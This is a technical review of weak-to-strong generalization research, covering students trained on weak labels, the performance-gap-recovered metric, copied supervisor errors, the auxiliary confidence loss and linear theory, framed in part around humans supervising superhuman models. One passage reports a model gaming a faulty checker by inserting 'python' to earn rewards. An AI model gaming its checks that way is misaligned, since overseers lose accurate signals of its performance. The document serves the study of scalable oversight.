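# Reliability of strong models trained on noisy or biased labels, and how to measure it

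## The training set-up and what accuracy leaves out

Classifiers are machine-learning models that sort inputs into categories. They learn from labelled examples, such as film reviews tagged positive or negative. Weak supervision means training on cheap, partly wrong labels because careful ones cost too much or nobody can supply them. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) lists smaller models, hand-written rules, language models acting as judges and human experts among the usual sources of these labels. A model trained on such labels often becomes more accurate than their source. It can also keep some of the source's mistakes, and a user cannot tell which ones from the model's overall accuracy.

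The supervisor is the source of the labels, and the student is the model that learns from them. The supervisor's labels are called weak labels. Clean labels are labels the experimenters know to be correct.

### Supervisor, student and ceiling

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 paper from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues laid out the design that experiments on the problem still follow. They took a small language model, already pretrained on a large body of text, and trained it further on half of a dataset with clean labels. This model, the supervisor, then labelled the other half, and a much larger pretrained model, the student, trained on those weak labels. A second copy of the larger model trained on clean labels. Its score, called the strong ceiling, estimates how well the student could do with correct labels. All three models then answered the same test questions, for which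 the experimenters had the correct answers. When a rule or a person produces the weak labels, there is no supervisor model to train, but the rest of the design stays the same.

Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when a student model trains only on weak labels and still outperforms its supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. Burns and colleagues propose that the student already has much of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so the labels only have to show which task the trainers want done. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked.

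When a student model is trained on labels worse than it could produce, the reason is often money. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) describes the ordinary case, in which accurate labels are expensive but a simple rule or an existing language model can easily supply rough ones. The student could label the data better, but only after it has been trained, and training requires labels.

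In other cases there are no better labels to buy. Burns and colleagues had in mind future models whose work people cannot check, such as a million lines of complicated code. Training such a model on human judgements gives a strong student a weak supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the experiment in the same terms, with the small model standing in for humans and the large one for models smarter than humans. The analogy is incomplete, though, because the experimenters need clean labels to establish the strong ceiling, and nobody would have those labels in the case they care about. They can therefore compute scores that depend on the ceiling only in the laboratory.

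### Random noise and systematic error

Suppose someone tagging reviews hits the wrong key about once in twenty reviews. This is random label noise, because nothing in the text of a review predicts the error. Now suppose a rule does the tagging and marks every review containing the word "incredible" as positive, an example from Lang and colleagues. The rule gives "An incredible waste of two hours" a positive label, along with every other complaint that contains the word. This error is systematic because it follows a pattern in the input, so a student can learn it.

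If a random process flips 20% of the labels, about 80% of the labels on any kind of review are still correct. A student trained to agree with as many labels as possible therefore does best by answering correctly everywhere, and with enough data it can become far more accurate than its labels. The rule, by contrast, mislabels nearly all the complaints that contain "incredible", so a student that can recognise these complaints agrees with more labels by repeating the mistake.

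A rule or a fixed model makes no random errors. Lang and colleagues point out that such a supervisor gives the same wrong label whenever it meets the same input, with no separate process corrupting the labels. The outcome then depends on whether the particular student can learn the pattern. In their example, the rule labels reviews by the words "incredible" and "horrible" and skips reviews with neither word. A student that uses only word counts can put all its weight on those two words, match every weak label and repeat every mistake. Lang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into numbers reflecting its meaning. Among the negative reviews that the rule covered, the rule mislabelled 11%, and the student got 4% wrong in the worst of five training runs. Among the positive ones, the rule mislabelled 33% and the student got 35%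 wrong. A single accuracy figure for both classes would combine the clear improvement on negative reviews with the slightly worse result on positive ones.

Other experiments vary the kind of error more directly. Burns and colleagues found that students learned much better from randomly flipped labels than from equally accurate labels whose errors they could easily imitate. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the largest of the four main models gave the correct solution 59% of the probability it divided between that solution and the possible wrong ones, where 50% would mean no preference. When a single false rule produced the wrong solutions for each type of problem,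 none of the four models favoured the correct solution. But correct solutions had a slight advantage over those produced by another kind of false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a derivation, so the consistency of the errors is not the only factor. These models were also tiny and had no earlier training, unlike the students in weak-to-strong experiments.

Researchers have studied the distinction in more detail in reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, where a program rewards a model's answers if they pass its check. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, define a checker's error as random if, given the true verdict, it is independent of the question and the answer, and as systematic if it is a function of them. They trained models on decimal sums with deliberately faulty checkers. Moderate random noise delayed learning but had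 little effect on the final result. When a checker rewarded any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text with arbitrary numbers, and its performance fell to almost nothing. This kind of collapse could happen even when the checker's rate of false approvals started very low.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of this kind and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Their survey also shows that tolerance to random noise has limits. With the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, one model still scored 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% without noise, but another collapsed when 30% were flipped. These findings should be applied to weak labels with some care. A model in reinforcement learning can stumble on outputs that the checker wrongly accepts and then produce more of them. A student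 trained on a fixed set of labels cannot do this, so systematic errors probably escalate less.

Random errors can do more harm than non-random ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares two sets of equally accurate labels, used as worked examples in a long prompt. A language model generated one set, and the other had random errors. The generated labels gave substantially better results. The paper suggests this may be because they were closer to the model's own understanding of the task.

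Real-world label errors seldom resemble the keyboard slips. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites a statistical test showing that label errors in Clothing1M, a widely used set of clothing images, depend on the image. It adds that some methods for handling noise can do considerably worse on such errors than on uniform random flips. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also describes real-world noise as often systematic and ambiguous.

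The supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to the errors the student will inherit. In a small mathematical example, Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student ends with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether it can represent the largest part of the supervisors' error.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues score a student by its place between the supervisor and the strong ceiling. Their measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), is

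PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR. A student that matches the ceiling, meaning the student trained on clean labels, has a PGR of 1. Li and Cai note that beating the supervisor and matching the ceiling are separate benchmarks, and that neither implies the other. A student with a PGR of 0.1 meets the first but falls well short of the second.

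PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the absolute level of performance. Accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% for supervisor, student and ceiling give a PGR of 0.5, and so do 94%, 95% and 96%. When the gap is that narrow, though, chance variation in the test sample can change the score a lot. PGR is still the main metric in the field. Wen, Qiu and colleagues use it to rank training methods on yes-or-no tasks in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's 2026 project.

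### Corrected, copied and new mistakes

On a yes-or-no task, three quantities fix the student's accuracy. Let *a* be the supervisor's accuracy and *c* the share of the supervisor's correct answers with which the student agrees. Let *e* be the copying rate, the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats. Then

student accuracy = *a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)

The first term covers the items that both the supervisor and the student got right. The second covers the supervisor's mistakes that the student corrected. This second term assumes that there are only two possible answers, so a student that disagrees with a wrong label must be right. With three or more answers, the student could replace one wrong answer with another, and the formula would count the new answer as correct.

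Computing *c* and *e* requires both the supervisor's answers and the correct answers on the test items. Burns and colleagues converted 22 language datasets into roughly balanced yes-or-no tasks and saved the weak labels on the test items, so both values can be computed. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly has *c* = 1 and *e* = 1, so its accuracy equals the supervisor's and its PGR is 0. Burns and colleagues expect a student that simply fits its weak labels to become a perfect imitator if it has unlimited training data.

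Subtracting *a* from both sides of the identity gives the student's gain over its supervisor:

gain = (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*) − *a*(1 − *c*)

The student's accuracy minus the supervisor's equals the share of items on which the student corrects the supervisor, minus the share on which the student is wrong and the supervisor was right. Accuracy and performance gap recovered (PGR) depend only on the difference between these two shares.

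Take a test of 1,000 items on which the supervisor scores 70%, the strong ceiling 90% and the student 80%. PGR is (80 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.5. Two quite different students fit these figures:

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supervisor mistakes repeated, out of 300 | 150 | 200 |
| Supervisor mistakes corrected | 150 | 100 |
| New mistakes, out of 700 | 50 | 0 |
| Total mistakes | 200 | 200 |
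| Agreement where the supervisor is right (*c*) | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Copying rate (*e*) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| PGR | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model with the same accuracy could have copied any number of mistakes from 0 to 200, with new mistakes making up the rest.

The difference matters to anyone who checks the student by comparing its answers with its supervisor's. Student A disagrees with the supervisor on 200 items and is right on 150 of them, so 50 of its 200 mistakes are among the disagreements. Student B disagrees on only 100 items and is right on all of them. Its 200 mistakes are all among the 900 items on which it agrees with the supervisor, so the comparison reveals none of them.

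A model trained on weak labels can repeat the supervisor's mistakes even if the labels didn't cause them, because some items are hard for any model. The ceiling model, which has never seen a weak label, will also miss some of the items that the supervisor missed. If 80 of the ceiling model's 100 mistakes were on those items, its copying rate would be 0.27, and only a rate well above that in the model trained on weak labels would be evidence that the labels caused some of its mistakes.

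When two systems are both accurate, most test items do little to tell them apart. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image classifiers with people, makes this point and treats the few errors as the most informative items. For a student with weak labels, a single accuracy figure leaves open:

- whose errors these are, the supervisor's or the student's own;
- whether a user can trust the student's confidence;
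- which groups suffer most from the errors;
- what happens on unfamiliar inputs.

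## OpenAI's 2023 experiments: which supervisor mistakes the student copies

Burns and colleagues coined the term "weak-to-strong generalization," and researchers still compare new training methods with their results. The student models nearly always outperformed their supervisors but still copied many of the supervisors' mistakes.

### Models and tasks

The language models all belonged to the GPT-4 family. They shared GPT-4's general design and pretraining data, but pretraining GPT-4 took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest model. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of this family, not the older model GPT-2. The models had only been pretrained, not trained to follow instructions.

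The team turned the 22 language datasets into yes-or-no tasks, splitting each multiple-choice question into separate questions about whether a given answer was correct. Guessing scores 50% on these tasks. The supervisor's labels were probabilities, such as a 70% chance of "yes", and the student trained to match them.

In the chess puzzles, the model received the moves leading up to a position and had to produce the best next move. The supervisor and the student each trained on 50,000 puzzles.

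The last task was reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. Burns and colleagues used comparisons that OpenAI had collected for ChatGPT. The clean labels are people's preferences, which are less clear-cut than the best move in a chess puzzle.

The team repeatedly checked results against clean labels while developing its methods, which risks tuning the methods to those labels. To limit this risk, it set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until the methods were ready.

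### How much of the gap the students recovered

In ordinary training, which the paper calls naive finetuning, the student learns to match the weak labels and nothing else. The results differed sharply between tasks:

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance gap recovered (PGR) | Often above 50% for the largest students | From near 0 to above 40% | About 10%, almost never above 20% |
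| PGR as the student grows | Rises | Falls | Stays low |
| Most helpful change to training | Auxiliary confidence loss | Supervisors of intermediate size | Extra training on the conversations |

With a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap on language tasks. On chess, the students that scored well were only somewhat larger than their supervisors. Some chess students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same pretrained model without finetuning. PGR does not measure this damage because its formula omits the student's performance before training on the weak labels.

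Training through a chain of progressively larger models improved results on chess puzzles. A small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, with two intermediate models before the final student. The same procedure brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling. Reward modelling did improve when the team first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training.

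The basic finding holds for other models. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, used Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion. The group excluded four datasets on which supervisor, student and ceiling were all almost perfect. The student beat the supervisor on all 21 others.

Students trained in the ordinary way on weak labels still perform well below those trained on correct ones. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes this gap as persistent and proposes learning which weak labels to trust. On newer tests, most of the baselines Wen and colleagues tuned by hand closed only about 20% of the gap, although their AI agents later closed 97% on one of those tests.

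### Counting the copied mistakes

The simplest measure of imitation is agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. If *a* is the supervisor's accuracy, *c* the student's agreement with its correct answers and *e* the copying rate, then

agreement = *a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)·*e*

A student that copied no mistakes could agree with a 70% accurate supervisor on at most 70% of the questions, so agreement above the supervisor's accuracy proves that the two share some mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement after ordinary training was consistently high, and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, on all three kinds of task and at every model size.

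They then split the test questions by whether the supervisor was right, which gives *c* and *e* separately. On yes-or-no tasks there is also a useful shortcut. Subtracting agreement from the student's accuracy gives

accuracy − agreement = (1 − *a*)(1 − 2*e*)

A student's accuracy can exceed its agreement with the supervisor only if it copies fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes. With the auxiliary confidence loss, a change to training explained below, this happened in a handful of settings, where the students corrected most of their supervisors' mistakes.

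#### Copying during training

Burns and colleagues also tracked the students' accuracy on clean labels during training. When the student was only slightly larger than the supervisor, accuracy usually rose throughout. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first but started falling well before the end of the first pass through the training data.

The student's accuracy fell before it had seen any example twice, because it was learning how the supervisor makes mistakes, and this carries over to new questions. Overfitting usually means that a model memorises particular training examples, often after seeing them several times. A test against held-out weak labels cannot fully expose the problem seen here, since a student that imitates the supervisor's mistakes scores better on it.

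To estimate the damage, the team chose the point in training where each student did best on clean test labels. For reward modelling, stopping there improved PGR by about 5 percentage points. For language tasks, it improved PGR by 15 points over training to the end and by 10 points over stopping where the student best matched held-out weak labels. Stopping by weak labels therefore recovered only about a third of the possible improvement. The team calls stopping on clean labels "cheating" because it requires the correct answers. The estimates may also be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is likely to be partly luck.

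*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern in artificial data. With good pretraining, the student's error quickly dropped below the supervisor's, then slowly rose back towards it when training went on too long. The student never beat the supervisor if its pretraining was poor.

EleutherAI offers an explanation in terms of prior belief and evidence. The weak labels fit the supervisor's rough rules better than they fit the truth, so the evidence favours the rules, but pretraining gives the student a strong initial leaning towards the truth. On this account, a short training run leaves much of that leaning in place and a long one gradually overrides it. Mathematical explanations of weak-to-strong generalization also commonly assume early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that other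 explanations assume the student has greater capacity than the supervisor, or that its training penalizes complexity more strongly or differently.

#### Larger students copied less

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors than smaller students did, even though larger models have more capacity to fit any set of labels, including wrong ones. This held on all three kinds of task, and on the language tasks agreement fell especially sharply on the supervisors' mistakes. The trend did not depend on early stopping. The team suggests that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data.

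A simpler explanation for part of the trend is that larger models get more questions right, including some that the supervisor missed, so their copying rate would fall even if they did not imitate the supervisor. Separating the two effects requires comparing each student with a ceiling model of the same size.

A student that copies a mistake may still have the information it needs for the right answer. The team tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict an answer from a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on clean labels reached 72% accuracy on the original pretrained model. After the model had trained on weak labels, new probes trained on clean labels reached 78%, noticeably better than the model's own answers. Finetuning the whole model on clean labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels therefore made the correct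 answers easier to extract, even though the student still copied some mistakes.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. Ordinary training penalises the student for departing from the weak label, even where the label is wrong and the student was about to answer correctly. The auxiliary confidence loss adds a second term, which rewards the student for sticking to its own answer. For each training question, it works as follows:

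1. Take the supervisor's label *w*, its probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Take the student's current probability of "yes" and turn it into a firm answer *h*, which is 1 if the probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.
3. Mix the two into a new target, (1 − α)·*w* + α·*h*.
4. Adjust the student so that its probability moves towards this target.

The weight α starts at 0, so training begins with the weak labels alone. It then rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The gradual start makes sense because the student's answers mean little until it has learned what the task is.

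Suppose the correct answer is "yes", and the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.3 while the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.3. If 0.8 is above the threshold, *h* is 1, and with α at 0.75 the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student can keep its answer. If the supervisor were certain of "no", the target would be 0.75, which still favours "yes". With α at 0.5, the value for the smaller students, that target would be exactly 0.5, so the student's answer could not outweigh the wrong label.

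The procedure doesn't check whether the student or the supervisor is right, so the extra term also strengthens the student's errors when the supervisor is right. The method can therefore help only when the student is right in most of its disagreements with the supervisor.

The threshold is also designed for balanced datasets, since the team set it so that exactly half of the questions in each batch counted as "yes". On unbalanced datasets, the developer would have to estimate the right share from the weak labels. The mechanism is practical only when there are few possible answers, and it made little difference for most models and datasets but a large one in a few.

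Burns and colleagues' confidence loss worked best where the size gap was greatest. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed less with its supervisor, mainly because it copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. It also overfitted less to the weak labels. For large gaps, using clean instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training improved PGR by 15 points in ordinary training, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

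The loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. When supervisor and student were close in size, it helped little or did harm. It also failed on some datasets where larger models did worse even with clean labels. EleutherAI, whose student was far smaller than GPT-4, found that the loss beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant in either of its two tests (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only slight improvements with small models from the GPT-2 series. Most of the evidence for a large effect therefore comes from the largest models in one family.

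Many standard remedies for noisy labels helped less. Burns and colleagues tried a loss designed to tolerate label noise and several ways of limiting how much the student could change, but none improved results significantly. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not at 70% to 80%. They also added random noise to the weak labels to make the supervisor harder to imitate. The students imitated it less well early in training, but their final performance was no better.

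### Why random flips average out

That last result follows from some simple probability. Take a yes-or-no question and let *p* be the probability that the correct label is "yes", given everything the student can see. Now flip each label with probability *r*, regardless of the question. A training label can say "yes" because the correct label was "yes" and survived, or because it was "no" and flipped:

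P(label says "yes") = (1 − *r*)·*p* + *r*·(1 − *p*) = (1 − 2*r*)·*p* + *r*

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

P(label says "yes") − ½ = (1 − 2*r*)(*p* − ½)

As long as *r* is below one half, the factor (1 − 2*r*) is positive, so the labelled probability is on the same side of one half as *p* and the majority label is still the right one. If *p* is 0.9 and 30% of labels flip, "yes" appears with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.66. A student that learns this probability and picks the more likely answer will output "yes", as it would with clean labels.

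The student needs more data when the labels are noisy. At a 30% flip rate, the majority label is wrong about 16% of the time with five labels on equivalent questions, and about 2% of the time with 25. A flip rate of *r* shrinks the right answer's lead by a factor of (1 − 2*r*), and the number of labels needed to detect that lead is inversely proportional to its square. A 30% flip rate therefore requires about six times as many labels as clean data, and a 45% rate about 100 times as many. At 50% the labels carry no information, and above that the majority is usually wrong.

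This argument fails when the errors follow a learnable pattern, because the error rate then depends on the question. Suppose the labels are wrong on the longest 30% of questions and right on the rest. The average error rate is still 30%, but every label on a long question is wrong, so more data only makes the wrong majority on those questions clearer.

A student can match all of these labels by answering short questions correctly and long ones wrongly. Its accuracy is then 70%, the same as its supervisor's, and its PGR is 0. If the student could not detect length, the 30% of labels that are wrong would appear scattered among all the questions, and most labels would still be correct.

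The equation also shows why extra noise didn't help them. If the supervisor's pattern already makes the wrong answer, "no", the majority label on some group of questions, random flips shrink that majority toward one half but don't reverse it.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested these two extremes with linear probes on SciQ, a set of science questions. They took the internal numbers, or features, that one of their models produced for each question. Each supervisor was a probe that could use only the first 10 to 1,000 features, while the student could use all of them and so could imitate its supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions and labelled another 13,000 for the students. Their accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 84.5%.

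These students improved little on their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right, which shows that they had learned many of the mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the students were trained on limited data with a mild penalty on complexity.

The team then flipped the correct labels at random until they were exactly as accurate as each supervisor's. The same kind of student, trained on these labels, now became much more accurate than the labels themselves. Since the two sets of labels were equally accurate, the difference in results must come from the structure of the errors.

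In a third version, the team combined the two by adding different amounts of random noise to the labels of the 300-feature supervisor, which was 80.3% accurate. The students were roughly as accurate as the supervisor's original labels. They had copied the systematic errors but not the random ones, as the calculation above predicts.

#### Six sets of labels with the same error rate

The probes are an artificial case, so the team also finetuned whole language models. For each dataset it prepared six sets of labels, all with the same error rate as a small supervisor model:

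- the labels of the small model itself;
- correct labels with random flips;
- correct labels with flips on the longest questions;
- correct labels with flips on the shortest questions;
- correct labels with flips where the ceiling model was least confident;
- correct labels with flips where the ceiling model was right and most confident.

Label flips on long or short questions are easy to imitate because question length predicts them. Flips based on the ceiling model's confidence follow subtler patterns. They can fall on the questions where that model is least confident, which a student would often struggle with even if the labels were clean. When they fall instead on questions the ceiling model answers confidently and correctly, the wrong labels contradict the answers a model of that size is best at giving.

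On the three datasets shown, PGR varied widely between the six sets. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gives better results when the errors are harder to imitate, and that the confidence loss can help even when they are easy to imitate. They call the experiments preliminary.

Students trained on the small model's own labels often improved at first and later learned its errors. They learned the errors much faster when labels were flipped on the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when the flips were random. A stopping rule that works for one supervisor may therefore fail for another with the same accuracy.

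#### A larger test on medical images

Xu, James and Ryu (2026) made the same comparison with medical images in *From Theory to Decision Rule*. Their supervisor was BiomedCLIP, a model trained on images and captions from biomedical papers. It labelled images of lymph-node tissue as cancerous or healthy and was wrong on 27.2% of them. The students were image networks trained on 50,000 of these labels and a few expert labels. The researchers scored the students by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random cancerous image above a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

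A student trained on labels with random flips at the same error rate scored between 0.94 and 0.96. With BiomedCLIP's labels, it scored 0.84 to 0.85, about the same as BiomedCLIP. Five other network designs, the largest with 11 times as many parameters, scored close to that. In the language experiments, by contrast, larger students copied fewer mistakes. A likely reason for the difference is that most of the image networks had been pretrained only on everyday photographs, so greater size added little knowledge of cancer tissue. The image networks were also smaller than their supervisor, so the experiment is more a test of error structure than of weak-to-strong generalization.

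BiomedCLIP's 50,000 weak labels were valuable when there were almost no expert labels. Adding them raised the score of a student with ten expert labels from 0.58 to 0.85, but lowered the score of a student with 5,000 expert labels from 0.97 to 0.87. In both cases, the weak labels moved the student's score towards BiomedCLIP's own.

Random errors did more damage than BiomedCLIP's errors on chest X-rays, where Xu and colleagues asked the student to detect many different findings, most of them rare. Training on BiomedCLIP's labels gave a slightly better AUC, by 0.03 to 0.04. BiomedCLIP only judged whether an X-ray looked abnormal, but this was still some evidence for most of the findings. Random errors can hide a rare finding. Suppose 100 of 5,000 images show it. If 28.3% of the labels flip, about 72 of those images keep their positive label and about 1,390 images without the finding gain one,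 so the true cases can disappear among the false ones. Random errors therefore do less harm only when there is enough data to identify the majority label, which can take a great deal of data for rare categories.

### Differences from human supervision

Burns and colleagues point out two ways their experiments may be easier than the real problem of people supervising models more capable than themselves.

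#### People may be easier to imitate

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so future models will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. A model trained on human judgements could then learn to give the answers a person would give, including the wrong ones. The students in these experiments had no comparable training in imitating small language models. If that is why the larger students copied fewer mistakes, the trend might not hold under human supervisors.

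The team added the supervisor's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student could then match its labels by repeating the verdict. Average PGR fell to 0.002 with ordinary training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original questions. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average was so uncertain that it may not differ from zero. This is a worst case, because real supervisors don't add their answers to the questions, but it shows that a student with enough knowledge to correct its supervisor may not use it when copying is easy.

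#### Pretraining may have covered the tasks

The other concern is that the student may have seen similar tasks during pretraining. Its pretraining data probably included simple science questions much like those in SciQ, with human-written answers. If so, the weak labels only had to bring out something the student had already seen people do. Human text would not contain examples of a superhuman model's most advanced abilities, so weak labels might be less effective at bringing them out.

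Burns and colleagues used image models to test whether the effect needs such examples. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with 56.6% accuracy on this test. The students were linear probes on two DINO models. One student reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the other reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. Their PGRs were 58% and 42%. The more accurate student had the lower PGR because its ceiling was much higher. Both students beat their supervisor even though the DINO models had been pretrained on images without category labels. But people can recognise these categories, so the result is only weak evidence about abilities beyond the human level.

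## A linear student: which part of the error gets through

The students in the DINO experiment were linear probes on a fixed pretrained network. Li and Cai derive an exact formula for the error that students of this kind inherit. Their formula covers tasks where the answer is a number, such as a price or a score, and where error means the average squared distance from the correct number. They also prove that unlabelled data alone is not enough to tell whether a student has improved on its supervisor.

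### Splitting the supervisor's error

Suppose every input has three independent features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The target (the correct answer) is a weighted sum of the three. The supervisor can use all of them, but the student can use only *u* and *z*, because *v* is missing from its pretrained features.

The average square of a sum *a*·*u* + *b*·*z* + *c*·*v* is *a*² + *b*² + *c*², since the product of two different features averages to zero. The rest takes three steps:

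1. Write the supervisor's error as *a*·*u* + *b*·*z* + *c*·*v*. Its average square is *a*² + *b*² + *c*². Let *t* be the weight of *v* in the target.
2. Training finds the sum of *u* and *z* that comes closest to the weak labels. That sum has the supervisor's weights on *u* and *z*, and nothing for *v*.
3. The student's error is therefore *a*·*u* + *b*·*z* − *t*·*v*. The student has inherited the supervisor's errors on *u* and *z* in full. It has lost the supervisor's error on *v*, but also the target's own *v*.

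Squaring and averaging gives

student error = *t*² + (*a*² + *b*²)

gain = supervisor error − student error = *c*² − *t*²

The term *t*² is the error the same student would make if it trained on clean labels. It corresponds to the strong ceiling, but here it is a floor because lower error is better.

Li and Cai prove the same for any number of features. The predictions available to the student form a subspace, which means that adding or rescaling them gives another available prediction. Training projects the labels onto this subspace: it picks the nearest available prediction. Let *e* be the supervisor's error, *Pe* the part of it inside the subspace, *Qe* the part outside, and *A* the floor. With ‖ ‖² for the average square,

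student error = *A* + ‖*Pe*‖²

gain = ‖*Qe*‖² − *A*

The student's error is its floor plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. Its gain over the supervisor is the part it cannot represent, minus the floor. In the earlier example, two supervisors with errors of 5 led to student errors of 3 and 6. The floor there is 2, and each supervisor's error consists of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1. The student's error is 2 + 1 = 3 if it can represent only the small part, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it can represent only the large one.

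A student that can reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly does no better than the supervisor. In the three-feature example, the supervisor in this case gives *v* no weight, so its error on *v* is the part of the target it leaves out. This makes *c*² equal to *t*², so the gain is zero. OpenAI's science-question probes came close to this case and hardly improved on their supervisors.

The formula for the gain does not include the representable part of the error. If a supervisor's error on *u* grows, its total error and the student's grow by the same amount, so the difference between them does not change. A student can therefore show a large gain no matter how much error it inherits.

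### When disagreement equals improvement

The identity for a single supervisor goes back to Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They studied the case where the student can represent the target perfectly, so the floor is zero. The gain then equals the misfit, their term for the average squared difference between the student's and the supervisor's answers. Both are *c*², and computing the misfit requires no clean labels.

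Their theorem covers more than subspaces. It requires only that the student's available predictions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also available. If the target belongs to this set and the student finds the prediction closest to the weak labels, then

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

This follows from the triangle formed by the supervisor, the student and the target. The student is the point nearest the supervisor in a convex set that contains the target, so the angle at the student is at least a right angle. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to target is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances. This holds for any supervisor function.

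Charikar and colleagues tested the relation on artificial data, essay scores, French reviews, and three molecular datasets, where the models had to predict physical properties. For the molecules, the student was a linear layer on top of MolBERT, a network pretrained on molecular structures, and the supervisors were much smaller networks with little pretraining. The gain was close to the misfit in all of these tests.

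They then swapped the roles, so that the model with the better features supervised the one with the worse features. Now the misfit matched the student's *loss* of accuracy. The same happened without a deliberate swap when both models had little pretraining data. The larger network, which was the student, had learned worse features than the smaller one and ended up less accurate than its supervisor. A given amount of disagreement can therefore mean a gain or a loss of about the same size, depending on which model has the better features, and network size alone doesn't determine that.

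The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the student can represent the target. For a student that can only approximate it, Charikar and colleagues prove a weaker version with correction terms. One term is proportional to the square root of the floor, so a floor of 0.01 can produce a correction on the order of 0.1. The effect of these corrections showed up in experiments. The team proposed choosing the supervisor with the smallest difference between supervisor error and misfit (error minus misfit), which should bound the student's error. On two sets of molecules, this method picked the best of eight students. On the third, it picked one with an error of 5.0 when the best had 3.8, and some of the supposed bounds were negative, which is impossible for a squared error.

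### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

With a floor above zero, the misfit is (*t* + *c*)² and the gain is *c*² − *t*². If *q* = *t* + *c* is the weight that the supervisor gives to *v*, then

gain = *q*² − 2·*t*·*q*

We can measure *q* from unlabelled data because it is the difference between the supervisor's answers and the student's, but we can't measure *t* this way because it is part of the target. Li and Cai illustrate this with two possible worlds. In both, the supervisor's labels are 2*u* + *z* + *v*, so the student learns 2*u* + *z*. The target is *u*/2 + *v* in one world and −*u*/2 − *v* in the other.

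| | Target *u*/2 + *v* | Target −*u*/2 − *v* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supervisor's error | 1.5*u* + *z* | 2.5*u* + *z* + 2*v* |
| Its average square | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Part the student can represent | 3.25 | 7.25 |
| Part it cannot represent | 0 | 4 |
| Floor | 1 | 1 |
| Student's average squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |
| PGR, with errors in place of accuracies | −0.44 | 0.29 |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |

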